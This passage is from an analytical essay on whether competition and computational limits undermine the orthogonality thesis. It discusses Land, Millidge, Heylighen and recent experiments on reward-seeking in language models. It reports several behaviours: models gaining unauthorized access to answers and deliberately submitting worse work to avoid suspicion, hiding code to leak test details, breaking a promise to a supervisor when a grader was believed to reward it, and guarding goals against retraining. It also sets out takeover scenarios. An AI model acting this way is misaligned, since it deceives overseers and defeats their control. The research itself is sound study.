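Much of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who attacked orthogonality on his blog in the 2010s. Pollack quotes Land's central claim in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". Omohundro drives are means that are useful for almost any goal, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, and Land thinks they are the only real final goals. In his view, nature has only ever produced a final goal by exaggerating something useful, as when an animal that explored to find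 food has descendants that explore for the sake of exploring.

Pollack finds this history plausible. Land adds that looking for purposes outside nature has no chance of success, which Pollack calls a statement of faith. Pollack says that if nature is all there is, he can choose any goals he likes, including loving his neighbour.

Land's history also gives no reason to favour intelligence over other exaggerated means. An AI that learned to make paperclips because they earned its owner money, and then came to want them for their own sake, would have acquired its final goal in the same way Land describes.

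In Land's version of the Gandhi story, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land thinks refusing is self-defeating, because it means trusting something more than he trusts intelligence to decide what is right. That conclusion seems hasty, since Gandhi could refuse the pill and look for a safer way to become smarter.

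A paperclip maximizer might take the pill even if it didn't value intelligence for its own sake. If the pill let it make a thousand times as many paperclips but had a 50% chance of erasing its goal, the expected number would still rise 500-fold, even if the agent made none after losing the goal. If it kept the goal, it would accept the same gamble again. After ten such pills, the chance that it still wanted paperclips would be about one in a thousand. So a maximizer could lose its goal by repeatedly choosing the option with the most expected paperclips. This is a better argument for Land's conclusion than the one he gives, though it works only while the gains keep multiplying and the agent has no safer way to improve. Rivals make the gamble more likely because they leave the agent less time to look for a safer way.

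### Paperclips can wait

Orthogonalists reply that an agent can pursue intelligence and resources very well without valuing them for their own sake. A paperclip maximizer and an agent that only wants to hoard matter may both need to build an interstellar probe, which means collecting titanium, which means laying track for the carts that carry it. Nearly all the thinking goes into the track, the carts and the probe. The paperclip maximizer also has to make sure it can still use the matter for paperclips at the end, but the hoarder likewise has to make sure its methods don't cause it to lose control of the matter. Any agent that can build a factory can already plan many steps toward a distant goal, and one more step adds little work.

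The maximizer can also put off both translating its goal and making paperclips until the competition is over. Until then, it does whatever an agent that wanted only power would do. If the competition never ended, the goal would survive without producing any paperclips, and nobody could tell the agent from a pure power-seeker by watching it.

Competition would still remove some agents. One that spent a tenth of its income on paperclips every year would fall behind one that reinvested everything. This selects for patience, but an agent can patiently pursue paperclips, smiles or human welfare. Agents can do well in a long competition either by wanting power for its own sake or by patiently seeking it as a means. The sooner patient agents appear, the less agents' final goals have to change under competition.

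*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that a paperclip maximizer can do science and hoard computing power "for now", but argues that competition also tests whether an agent's motives hold up under reflection and surprises. That is a fair point about the resources it takes to guard a goal. The post is less convincing when it suggests that an agent clever enough to win would notice that its goal was a training artifact. The agent could notice this and not care, just as people go on loving their children while knowing that evolution gave them that love.

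### How large would the cost have to be?

Even a patient maximizer has to protect its goal, and it may also need to translate it over time. Whether this work matters depends on how much it slows the agent's growth.

Imagine two agents that start at the same size. While the rival doubles *T* times, the narrow agent completes only (1 − *c*)*T* doublings, where *c* is the share of its growth that it loses by having a narrow goal. The ratio of their sizes is then

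2^((1 − *c*)*T*) / 2^*T* = 2^(−*cT*)

The table shows how large the narrow agent is compared with its rival.

| Growth lost, *c* | After 50 doublings | After 100 doublings | After 150 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| 1% | 71% | 50% | 35% |
| 5% | 18% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.003% |

A 0.1% disadvantage barely matters over 100 doublings, while a 10% disadvantage nearly eliminates the narrow agent. Showing whether a narrow goal would survive therefore requires an estimate of its disadvantage, but neither side has one, and claiming that the disadvantage exists or that it is small isn't enough.

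Orthogonalists sometimes treat an extra 5% of computation as minor. They argue that an agent with a demanding goal should accept it, because the alternative is to build helpers that use less computation but hoard resources and never give them back. This is good advice for an agent choosing how to pursue its goal, but the extra computation could matter more when agents compete. If the agent also grew 5% more slowly than a rival of the same size, it would be only 3% as large by the time the rival had doubled 100 times. Extra computation may slow growth by much less than that, however, since an agent also needs time to mine ore and build power stations.

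The burden of translating the goal would probably also shrink as the agent grew. Working out what "paperclip" means in a new physics is mostly a single piece of research, which every factory can then use. If the agent loses 10% of its first doubling to this work, and half as much of each later one, the total loss never exceeds a fifth of a doubling. The narrow agent would stay above 87% of its rival's size however long they both kept growing. The burden of guarding the goal might not shrink in this way, because a larger agent has more copies and successors to check, so the selection argument is stronger for guarding than for translation.

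### When the race stops

Exponential growth can't last forever. A thousand-tonne data centre that doubled its mass 81 times would outweigh the Sun, and fewer than 160 doublings would use up all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. Suppose a narrow agent and its rival started at the same size, and the narrow agent's growth rate was 1% lower. If growth stopped after about 80 doublings, the narrow agent would still be 57% of its rival's size. It would hold more than a third of their combined resources, unless the rival then attacked it.

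Long before all that matter ran out, the speed of light would limit how fast an agent could reach more. If two agents expanded in opposite directions, the volume each controlled would grow roughly with the cube of the distance it had covered. An agent that moved 10% more slowly would control about 73% (0.9³) of its rival's volume. That proportion would stay the same over time, whereas if both agents kept doubling, a small difference in growth rate would leave the slower one with an ever smaller share.

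A narrow agent with an early lead can also stay ahead until there is no room left to grow. If it starts *h* doublings ahead but its goal slows its growth by a fraction *c*, its rival needs *h*/*c* doublings to catch up. A thousandfold lead is about ten doublings, so if the narrow agent grows 1% more slowly, the rival needs 1,000 doublings, far more than the universe has room for. If it grows 10% more slowly, the rival needs only 100.

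Agents might also agree to stop competing. Very intelligent agents would have good reason to avoid wasting resources on a race, and they might be able to inspect each other's code or hand power to a successor that served all their goals. The goals they had when they agreed could then last. How much selection changes those goals depends on how many generations of AIs build new AIs before the agreement.

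Selection might not favour intelligence. One reader of the post pointed out that ants do very well by being suited to their surroundings. Small programs that reproduced using very few resources, and copied useful tricks from competitors, might beat very clever agents by being fast, numerous and varied. lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with people to control the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than they could adapt. This is a good answer about ants, but it applies less clearly to programs that can copy a rival's inventions.

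### A winner with no rivals

The post calls lock-in its opponents' strongest argument. An agent with a narrow goal doesn't need to win every round of competition, because it might grow so quickly that it became a singleton and then keep everyone else from catching up. With no rivals, the formula would have nothing to compare, and a 10% handicap would only delay the paperclips.

lumpenspace's answer is that a singleton can't retire. It has to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its own descendants, and all of this takes intelligence. In the discussion, lumpenspace added that Rome, the Mongol khanate and the British Empire each dominated a smaller world without escaping selection. They stagnated or broke up, and their parts went on competing.

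A singleton would need to stay intelligent, but it could value intelligence as a means to its goal, just as it did during the race. The empires are also a weak comparison. Their rulers died, their provinces had populations with their own aims, and they had no way to copy a goal exactly from one generation to the next. A machine could keep saved copies of itself and compare each successor with them. It might also decline risky improvements that a rival would have forced it to accept. Errors could still build up, so the goal might not last forever, but it could outlast the stars.

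Selection might also continue inside the singleton. Its goal might sit in a simple part that scores possible futures, while the parts that make plans become more and more intelligent. The planning parts could then develop aims of their own and learn to work around the scorer. This is a real problem for anyone who wants to build an agent with a particular goal, but an agent this capable might not leave itself arranged that way. Good chess programs look further ahead and choose the move that does most to win the game, rather than having one part that always protects the queen and another that fights for the centre.

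Land's opponents often combine lock-in with the idea of a mathematically perfect expected-utility maximizer, and lumpenspace rightly objects that real neural networks are messier. But a messy agent that kept its goal for a century could still take everything people need to live. lumpenspace also acknowledges that a brittle optimizer with automated laboratories, hacking skills and money could cause enormous failures without being a reflective superintelligence, and says that most of the near-term danger probably comes from such systems.

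### What would count against the argument

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* commits itself to several tests. lumpenspace would become less confident if:

- increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major ontology shifts;
- self-modifying systems protected arbitrary inherited goals without drifting towards gaining more options;
- agents that optimized for intelligence routinely lost to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments;
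- reflection tended not to unsettle narrow goals, in people or in AIs.

The post adds that its view would be much less comforting if a singleton locked in a narrow goal before selection could act, even if the view is right about the long run.

The post deserves credit for naming these tests, but the one about agents losing is too strict. Orthogonalists need narrow agents only to keep up with agents that value intelligence, not to beat them, and a patient maximizer that behaved just like its rivals would roughly tie. A more useful experiment would give some agents a distant narrow goal and others a direct reward for growth, then measure how much more slowly the first group grew. Even that experiment would measure the slowdown only in environments that people could build, and we might learn little from it about an agent that had rewritten itself many times.

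Orthogonality is a claim about possible designs, so a defender could accept the whole selection argument and keep the thesis. If the tests confirmed that argument, the defender would have to give up only the expectation that the goals an AI happens to pick up in training will still determine the future after a long period of competition.

### Power for its own sake

If the critics are right, the agents left after competition will have power, growth or intelligence as final goals. Each of these is a maximizing goal, at least in the form the critics have in mind. lumpenspace says that a real superintelligence might be cold and utterly indifferent to whether people survive.

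Making paperclips and building computers both take matter and energy. An agent that wanted as much intelligence as possible would have reason to turn the Earth into computers, collect the Sun's energy and send probes to other stars. A patient paperclip maximizer would begin the same way. The two might act alike in every important respect for millions of years, until the maximizer decided it was safe to start making paperclips.

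Land calls the intelligence at the end of this process Pythia, after the priestess of the oracle at Delphi, and he welcomes it. Others accept much of his forecast but dread the outcome, and they have borrowed the name. In their version, more intelligent agents see further ahead and compound their power faster, and any agent that puts less than everything into its own power falls behind, until only power-seeking is left. Everyone on Earth dies, and the process consumes the planet and then the Sun. People who hold this view think the outcome is avoidable, because a powerful system with better values might check itself well enough to avoid drifting, but they think building one will take far more than today's training methods.

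So if the selection argument is right, growing intelligence fills the universe instead of paperclips, but people are no safer. lumpenspace would see a great difference between the two futures, because growing intelligence can produce new understanding and beauty, and paperclips can't. That difference matters to someone judging the universe as a whole, but it doesn't help the people whose planet becomes a computer. The danger would remain even if selection turned out to be weak. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, describes instrumental convergence as a separate reason to expect AIs to seek power and resources.

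Intelligence and power are also less clear-cut goals than they sound. An agent can become more intelligent in many ways, just as it can explore endless kinds of mathematics, so an agent that wanted "more intelligence" would have to decide what counted. It would also face ontology shifts, so it might have to do some of the goal translation that supposedly burdens only its rivals. Comparing options by how much power they give an agent doesn't always rank them, as Tarsney's work shows, so other preferences could settle some choices. Competition might therefore leave some arbitrary goals in place where they don't put an agent at a disadvantage.

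Similarly, an agent that gave up a millionth of its growth to look after people would still be more than 99.99% of its rival's size after 100 doublings, so selection would hardly favor the rival. But a fierce enough race could mean that protecting people takes far more resources. If competing factories released enough heat to boil the oceans, keeping everyone alive would require enormous shelters, and a millionth of the agent's resources might not be enough to build them.

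## Can a bounded, trained agent have a maximizing goal at all?

The arguments about storage, translation and competition all treat the goal as a separate part of the agent, which the rest of the agent can consult, copy or guard. Real agents, and neural networks in particular, may have no such part. If an agent's values are spread through everything it has learned, it has no separate place to store a pointer to a concept, even though the pointer needs only 50 bits. This is probably the most fundamental objection to the claim that simple goals take few computational resources.

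### Goals that lean with intelligence

Obliqueness is the view that becoming more intelligent changes an agent's values in partly predictable ways, but agents that start out different can stay different. It falls between strong orthogonality, which implies that intelligence and goals are independent, and Land's view, which locks them together along a diagonal. It also holds that an agent can't be divided neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that thought doesn't change. Guesses about the angle have ranged from 3 to 60 degrees off the diagonal, though it isn't clear what the angle would measure.

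The case for obliqueness rests on both the problem of ontology shifts and how agents with limited computing power think. No physical agent can maximize expected utility exactly in a complicated world. Less intelligent agents rely on habits and rules of thumb, which often conflict. More intelligent agents have a reason to resolve these conflicts. Suppose an agent holds pins, and prefers clips to pins, staples to clips, and pins to staples. It will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it will have its pins back and be three pence poorer. So the form of an agent's preferences tends to depend on how intelligent it is.

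The argument seems right about the form of an agent's goals, but it constrains their content very little. An agent can be perfectly consistent about paperclips, titanium cubes or staying in bed. The argument also weakens the hope that limited agents can't be maximizers, because it implies that the most capable ones will come closest to maximizing expected utility.

Inconsistent preferences are a serious obstacle to a long conspiracy that one mistake could ruin, but they do little to prevent steady accumulation. If an agent adds a factory in nine out of ten decisions and destroys one in every tenth, it will have gained 80 factories after 100 decisions. But if a plan needs 100 correct steps in a row, each with a 90% chance of going right and no opportunity to fix mistakes, it will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts.

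### Trading beliefs for desires

Another argument for obliqueness is that we can often redescribe an agent's values as beliefs, or the reverse, without changing what it does. Imagine two agents choosing a site for a factory. A factory on the hill will make 60 paperclips whatever happens. A factory in the valley will make 100 if the valley stays dry and 10 if it floods.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
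| Probability that the valley stays dry | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability that it floods | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Value of each paperclip if it stays dry | 1 | 1/2 |
| Value of each paperclip if it floods | 1 | 1 |
| Score for the hill | 60 | 40 |
| Score for the valley | 55 | 36.7 |

Agent B is more optimistic about the weather but cares less about paperclips made in dry conditions. All its scores are two-thirds of A's, so both agents build on the hill, and they would agree about any other site too. The trick works because an expected utility is a sum of products:

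P(state) × U(outcome) = [P(state) × *k*] × [U(outcome) / *k*]

Here *k* is 2 for the dry state and 1 for the flood. The new probabilities no longer add up to 1, but rescaling them multiplies every option's score by the same factor.

Evidence doesn't make the two agents choose differently either. Suppose both hear a dry-weather forecast, which is twice as likely before a dry season as before a flood. Agent A now values the valley at 70 and the hill at 60, while B values them at 42 and 36, so both move to the valley.

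People generally expect beliefs to change as an agent becomes more intelligent. If beliefs and values are interchangeable, it would be odd for values alone to be independent of intelligence. Yudkowsky's thought experiment about the aliens even relies on this exchange, replacing a strange desire for paperclips with a strange belief that paperclips will buy a galaxy. A more intelligent person would revise that belief, perhaps by asking which aliens are honest and what they would accept as a paperclip.

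But beliefs can be swapped for values mostly where evidence can't settle the matter. If half of a hundred similar valleys have flooded, B's estimate starts to look like a mistake and A's doesn't, so an observer has grounds for preferring one description. Whichever description is correct, A and B build the same factories on the same land. The argument therefore does nothing to protect the people who live on the hill, and it makes what an agent wants harder to check.

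### A market in mathematical beliefs

The most technical argument for obliqueness uses logical induction, a mathematical model of how to form sensible beliefs about statements one hasn't proved. It works like a betting market in which programs trade bets on mathematical statements, a theorem prover gradually settles the bets it can, and the market prices serve as probabilities. More programs join at every step, so the prices generally improve the longer the market runs. A computer could run this procedure, but far too slowly for practical use.

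Some bets never pay out, because the mathematical theory can neither prove nor refute the statement. Two well-run markets can give such a statement different probabilities forever, so unlimited thought doesn't lead to a single set of beliefs. Even so, these statements don't protect an arbitrary goal from revision, because nobody can tell in general which statements will never be settled, and their prices still move as the market brings them into line with everything else. If a designer adds a symbol for utility and lets the market price claims such as "a staple is worth half a paperclip", those prices will shift as the market runs, and different markets may settle on different answers.

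However, the designer could keep the goal outside the market by writing a fixed test for what counts as a paperclip and using the market only to estimate how many objects will pass it under each plan. The test would stay the same as the estimates improved, though she might need to translate it after an ontology shift. If an unprovable statement made it impossible to tell which plan was better, the goal would be partly intractable, which strong orthogonality already allows for. So logical induction is an example of a very good reasoner without fixed values, but it gives us no reason to think that all good reasoners must lack them.

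### What a replaceable goal costs

A separate goal might be possible but require too much computation to be worth having. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design from orthogonality at runtime. Orthogonality in design means people could build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to pursue any goal. Orthogonality at runtime means a single AGI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating.

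The second property requires an agent made of replaceable parts. A world model predicts each plan's outcome, a reward function ranks the outcomes, and a planner picks the plan whose outcome ranks highest.

Engineers often build less tidy agents because planning from scratch takes so much computation. If an agent looks six steps ahead and has ten options at each step, it has a million sequences to consider for every decision. Suppose each sequence takes one unit of computation. A developer could instead use a billion units once to train a network that goes straight from a situation to an action. After a thousand decisions, planning would have used as much computation as the training did. But the trained agent is less flexible, because a network trained for one reward may be useless for another. In the extreme case, the agent learns only the facts that matter to its own reward, and lacks any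 others it would need if someone later wanted it to do something else.

A paperclip maximizer doesn't need the full flexibility that Millidge rightly says takes a lot of computation, because it never has to switch to making smiles. On his account, specializing in one goal takes less computation, so the computation required for replaceable parts counts more against versatile agents than against single-minded ones. Readers of his post objected that the orthogonality thesis had always been about design, and Millidge agreed that he needed another name for what he was discussing, suggesting "well factoredness".

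His distinction does pose a problem for a maximizer that relies entirely on habit. An agent trained only to run a wire factory will have no habits for taking over a power grid. To do that, it would have to predict unfamiliar situations and judge which are better, which requires some of the general machinery that Millidge says takes a lot of computation. So an agent capable of causing a catastrophe probably can't rely on habits alone. But it may not need a permanent slot for a replaceable goal either. As one reader of Millidge's post pointed out, models trained on large amounts of human text can already pursue almost any goal a person might plausibly have. For these models, an instruction partly serves as the replaceable goal.

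### Values that filter what is relevant

Francis Heylighen takes the objection further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that an agent's values determine which options it thinks of, as well as which of those it chooses, and that it couldn't think effectively without help in generating options.

Heylighen's model is the living organism. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. He calls the taste a vicarious selector because it acts in place of natural selection, and earlier. Organisms have a huge number of these selectors, from cell membranes that keep out toxins to social norms, and no part of the organism combines their outputs into a single score. An animal heading for food may run when a twig cracks because fear overrides hunger.

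An agent without such filters faces the frame problem, which is that it cannot check everything that might be relevant. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. A 500-word answer using a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Heylighen imagines a paperclip maximizer trying to remove every possible obstacle to production. It has to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and also how its remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites, but the metal can rust.

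Heylighen says language models avoid this by continuing a text in ways that human writing makes plausible. In his view, they absorb human values along with human knowledge because the writers they learned from used both. He concludes that a model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production has zero probability of suggesting human flesh as a raw material.

He is right that an intelligent agent needs a way to ignore nearly everything. But chess is a strange example, since chess programs play superbly with a single goal and no exhaustive search. Some learned which positions to examine purely from winning and losing. A filter can therefore serve one goal as well as many. A maximizer also doesn't have to remove every obstacle in advance, because it can deal with problems such as termites when they appear.

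The claim about language models depends on how developers train them. Developers first train a model to predict human text. They then use reinforcement learning, often rewarding the model for solving a problem or passing a test, and this can favour actions that few human writers would recommend. Heylighen discusses reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing what the designer wanted, but he treats it mainly as a reason not to impose a rigid utility function. Experiments can investigate whether reward hacking also changes what a language model pursues.

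### Maximizing without a slot

A separate goal component is sufficient for maximizing behaviour, but not necessary. A large company, for example, doesn't have one. Its engineers, accountants and sales staff all want different things, and its mission statement may not mention money. Yet the company stops selling a product when a new tax makes it unprofitable, and expands abroad when a profitable market opens there. We can predict much of its behaviour by assuming that it wants profit, and people who live downstream of its factory have little reason to care where in the company that motive is located.

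So we need to know what behaviour would justify the same assumption about an AI. The most informative test is to change what leads to the supposed goal and see whether the behaviour changes with it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game, but that learned to run to the right instead. The two behaviours look identical while the coin is on the right, but moving the coin distinguishes them. A maximizer should also keep seeking more even when it has plenty, and find another route when someone blocks the first.

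An agent could pass all these tests in one setting and still not be the paperclip maximizer of the thought experiment. Suppose a company asks an AI to run a factory and make about a thousand paperclips. The table describes three ways the AI might go wrong.

| What the AI is doing | What happens in the factory | When it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing within a task | It makes as many paperclips as it can, far beyond the thousand | When the task ends |
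| Seeking reward | It makes whatever it thinks the grader counts, even if that is staples | When it expects no grader |
| Pursuing paperclips as a lasting final goal | It makes paperclips, and pleases the grader if that leads to more of them | When it can't get any more |

### Overshooting a target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models for runaway maximizing, using tasks based on biology and economics. Some tasks reflected the way organisms have to keep many quantities near a target. An animal, for example, can die from either too little water or too much. Other tasks required the model to balance several things worth accumulating. The models received simplified descriptions of each situation and made repeated decisions over a long run.

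Some runs ended in failures that Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe as resembling a runaway optimizer. A model could switch from keeping several quantities in balance to increasing one without limit, even where too much of it was undesirable. Nobody had given these models a maximizing goal, and the tasks required something else. The failures were only occasional, but a single one could be enough to cause harm if an AI were managing a reservoir.

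Language models can see their own earlier moves and have a strong tendency to continue patterns, which could explain at least some of these runs. A model that has taken 10 units, then 11, then 12 may take 13 simply because 13 comes next. The coin test would help distinguish this from maximizing. If the experimenter changed the task so that a different action produced more, a maximizer would switch to that action, while a model continuing a pattern would not.

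Averages can also hide runaway maximizing. Suppose a model should collect equal amounts of two goods, but it collects only the first in half of its runs and only the second in the other half. Every run has gone wrong, yet the average looks balanced. Anyone looking for runaway maximizing therefore has to examine individual runs.

An AI can do harm in pursuit of a task without wanting an unlimited amount of anything. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worsened solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the tests it had to pass. METR detected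 cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. Each of these tasks had an end point, so ruling out unlimited goals wouldn't rule out this kind of harm.

### Following the grader

In most situations, a model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, because graders usually reward the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their graders.

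The researchers generated fake documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, describing two fictional worlds. In the first world, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred the opposite. In the second, these preferences were swapped. The researchers trained one copy of a model on roughly 9,000 documents from the first world and another copy on roughly 9,000 from the second. Any difference in how the two copies then wrote code would show whether the model followed the grader's preferences or the users'.

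The documents described what both users and graders preferred, because an obedient model that read only about the grader's preferences might have concluded that users wanted the same thing. They left out how AIs behave, since the model could have copied that description. The experimenters also avoided simply stating the grader's preference in a prompt, which a capable model might have recognized as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

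They first tried the method on three models trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each had been trained to please. They then applied it to intermediate versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions favored the grader over other parties more than earlier versions did. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

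The most striking test examined honesty instead of coding style. The model had made an explicit promise to a supervisor and could complete its task only by breaking it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

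The odds of breaking the promise were higher under the first belief than under the second, by a factor of about two for the early version and nearly 70 for the late version. The two versions had studied the same kinds of documents and faced the same choice, so the documents alone can't explain why the gap grew. Further reinforcement learning had apparently changed how the model acted on a belief about its grader.

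This is good evidence that training can produce behaviour organized around a goal even when nobody has designed a component to hold one. When the experimenters moved the coin, the version from late in training pursued it. The evidence also makes Heylighen's account look incomplete, since there is no obvious reason why a model that only produced plausible continuations of human text would become more attentive to its grader as reinforcement learning went on.

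Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version trained to reward-hack. The average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the reward-hacking version.

The late version already broke its promise in nearly 87% of cases before it saw any documents, so the large gap arose mainly because it became much more honest when it believed honesty was rewarded. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because the documents kept drawing attention to honesty. The trend also varied between evaluations, all of which involved coding or similar work.

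*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It differs from o3 in too many ways for this to overturn the original result, but the finding is a reason to doubt that such training always produces reward-seeking.

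The experiments also did not measure how much reward would be enough. A model that picks the rewarded option out of two might want as much reward as possible, or only enough to reach some threshold. To tell these apart, an experimenter could keep offering a little more reward in exchange for more and more damage to something else, and see whether the model ever refused.

### Strategies that work everywhere

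It may seem odd that training would make a model care about graders when no reward depends on caring about graders. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how this can happen using the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form, with each attempt at a task playing the role of an organism, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

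The covariance is positive if attempts that show the trait tend to earn more reward than those that don't. Suppose half of a model's attempts involve thinking about what the grader will check, and these succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 50% of the time. If training copies attempts in proportion to their reward, the share that involve thinking about the grader rises from 50% to about 54.5% after one round and 86% after ten. If the trait starts in only 1% of attempts, it takes about 25 rounds to reach half of them, and if it starts in none, it never spreads.

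*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the idea on a simple system that chose from a fixed list of actions. The reward depended only on a hidden measure of each action's quality. Each action also had a second trait, whose correlation with quality the researchers varied. Although this trait had no effect on the reward, training made it more common when it went with high quality and rarer when it went with low quality. The Price equation closely matched the results in both cases.

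The variety of training tasks may matter too. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. If 10,000 training attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has at most 100 chances to earn reward, while working out what the grader will reward could help on all 10,000. In the toy model, even if reward-seeking starts out much rarer than the special tricks, enough variety lets it overtake them, and the variety required follows a scaling law.

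This is still a hypothesis about simplified mathematics. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is a step towards testing such ideas on real models. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can compare rival explanations quantitatively.

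Doing what the developer intends works as widely as working out what the grader will reward, provided graders reward the intended behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do about equally well in training, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. It also says developers may be able to make good motivations almost as successful, for example through inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions so that the rewarded behaviour conflicts less with what the developer asked for. So the mathematics gives us a reason to expect broad training to produce broad strategies, but it doesn't determine which one a model will learn.

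### From reward to a lasting goal

A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or because a low score would lead its developers to retrain it and remove some other goal. The method that Højmark and colleagues used can't distinguish these cases, since both models do what the grader rewards while the grader has power over them. They would behave differently once no grader could affect anything they cared about, because the second model could then pursue the goal it had been protecting, while the first would have lost what it was pursuing.

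Testing this would require a capable model to believe that nobody was checking or ever would. Models already treat some of these experiments as tests, so a well-behaved result is hard to interpret. Even people can be hard to classify. Someone may say one year that he helps others because it makes him happy, and the next that he looks after his own happiness so that he can help others, while behaving the same way in both.

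A lasting goal also has to be stored somewhere. Heylighen points out that a language model is active only while it is processing an input, and that training fixes its weights, so a conversation with one user doesn't affect its answers to another. That rules out a goal that develops between conversations, but not one that is already in the weights, because every conversation would begin with it. A model with such a goal could do a lot of harm even without remembering earlier conversations, particularly if it could save notes for later ones.

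The harder problem is whether what a model learns to pursue in training carries over to situations it has never met. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) note that agents often pursue unintended goals outside the situations they trained on, and that researchers have no principled way to predict which goals. They trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using more than 100 training pipelines, and observed their behaviour in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Their results suggest that salient features, the ones that stand out most, are important.

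Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as something a model does in a certain range of situations, and they note that the same model might think about graders while coding but not in ordinary chat. A plan to take over the world's resources would involve software, finance, negotiation and building power stations. A model that pursued reward only when working on software could do a great deal of damage there, but it would have no reason of its own to carry out the rest of the plan.

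## Do the limits make a harmful goal more likely or less likely?

An AI can only acquire goals that it can represent, pursue and keep. Limits on memory, computing time and concepts rule out most of the goals that anyone could define, including safe ones. They make a harmful goal less likely only if they rule out a larger fraction of the dangerous goals than of the safe ones.

### How removing goals can raise the risk

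Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals, all equally likely, and 500 are dangerous. If the limits remove 10% of the dangerous goals and 80% of the safe ones, 450 dangerous goals and 100 safe ones remain, so the dangerous share rises from 50% to 82%. If the limits instead remove 80% of the dangerous goals and 10% of the safe ones, they still remove 450 goals in total, but the dangerous share falls to 18%.

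More generally, if a share *d* of the goals is dangerous, and the limits remove a fraction *a* of the dangerous goals and a fraction *b* of the safe ones, the new dangerous share is

d(1 − a) / [d(1 − a) + (1 − d)(1 − b)]

The limits multiply the odds of a dangerous goal by (1 − a)/(1 − b), which is 4.5 in the first case and about 0.22 in the second. The total number of goals removed makes no difference. Limits that removed 99.9999% of the dangerous goals and the same percentage of the safe ones would leave the odds unchanged.

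The table applies the same two sets of limits to different starting shares.

| Dangerous share at the start | If the limits remove 10% of dangerous and 80% of safe goals | If the limits remove 80% of dangerous and 10% of safe goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 82% | 18% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 96% |

The last column is little reassurance to someone who initially thinks that 99% of goals are dangerous. To bring that share down to 1%, the limits would have to make a safe goal about 9,800 times as likely to survive as a dangerous one.

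### What the percentages assume

These numbers all depend on a weighting, which is a rule for how much each goal counts. Because there are infinitely many possible goals, "half of them" has no meaning without such a rule.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to argue that the chance of an AI's goal being dangerous is undefined until someone says how the goal is chosen. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the edge, then draw a straight line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the line. It is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line at right angles to it, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

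Carlsmith gives a more everyday example in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we want to guess where he ate. If every restaurant is equally likely, there is a 91% chance he ate Chinese food. If we have no idea which cuisine he prefers, it may make more sense to treat the cuisines as equally likely, which gives 50%. If Bob loves Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters.

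At least three ways of weighting goals seem natural. The first gives every definable goal the same weight. The limits then rule out nearly all goals, because nearly every definable goal is a patternless list that no agent could store. The second gives more weight to goals with short descriptions, perhaps halving the weight for each extra bit. The third weights each goal by how often real developers and training methods would produce an agent that has it.

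The third weighting is the one that matters for risk. It already gives zero weight to goals that no agent could hold, because developers never produce agents with those goals, so applying the limits doesn't change it. The formula is useful only for correcting one of the cruder weightings.

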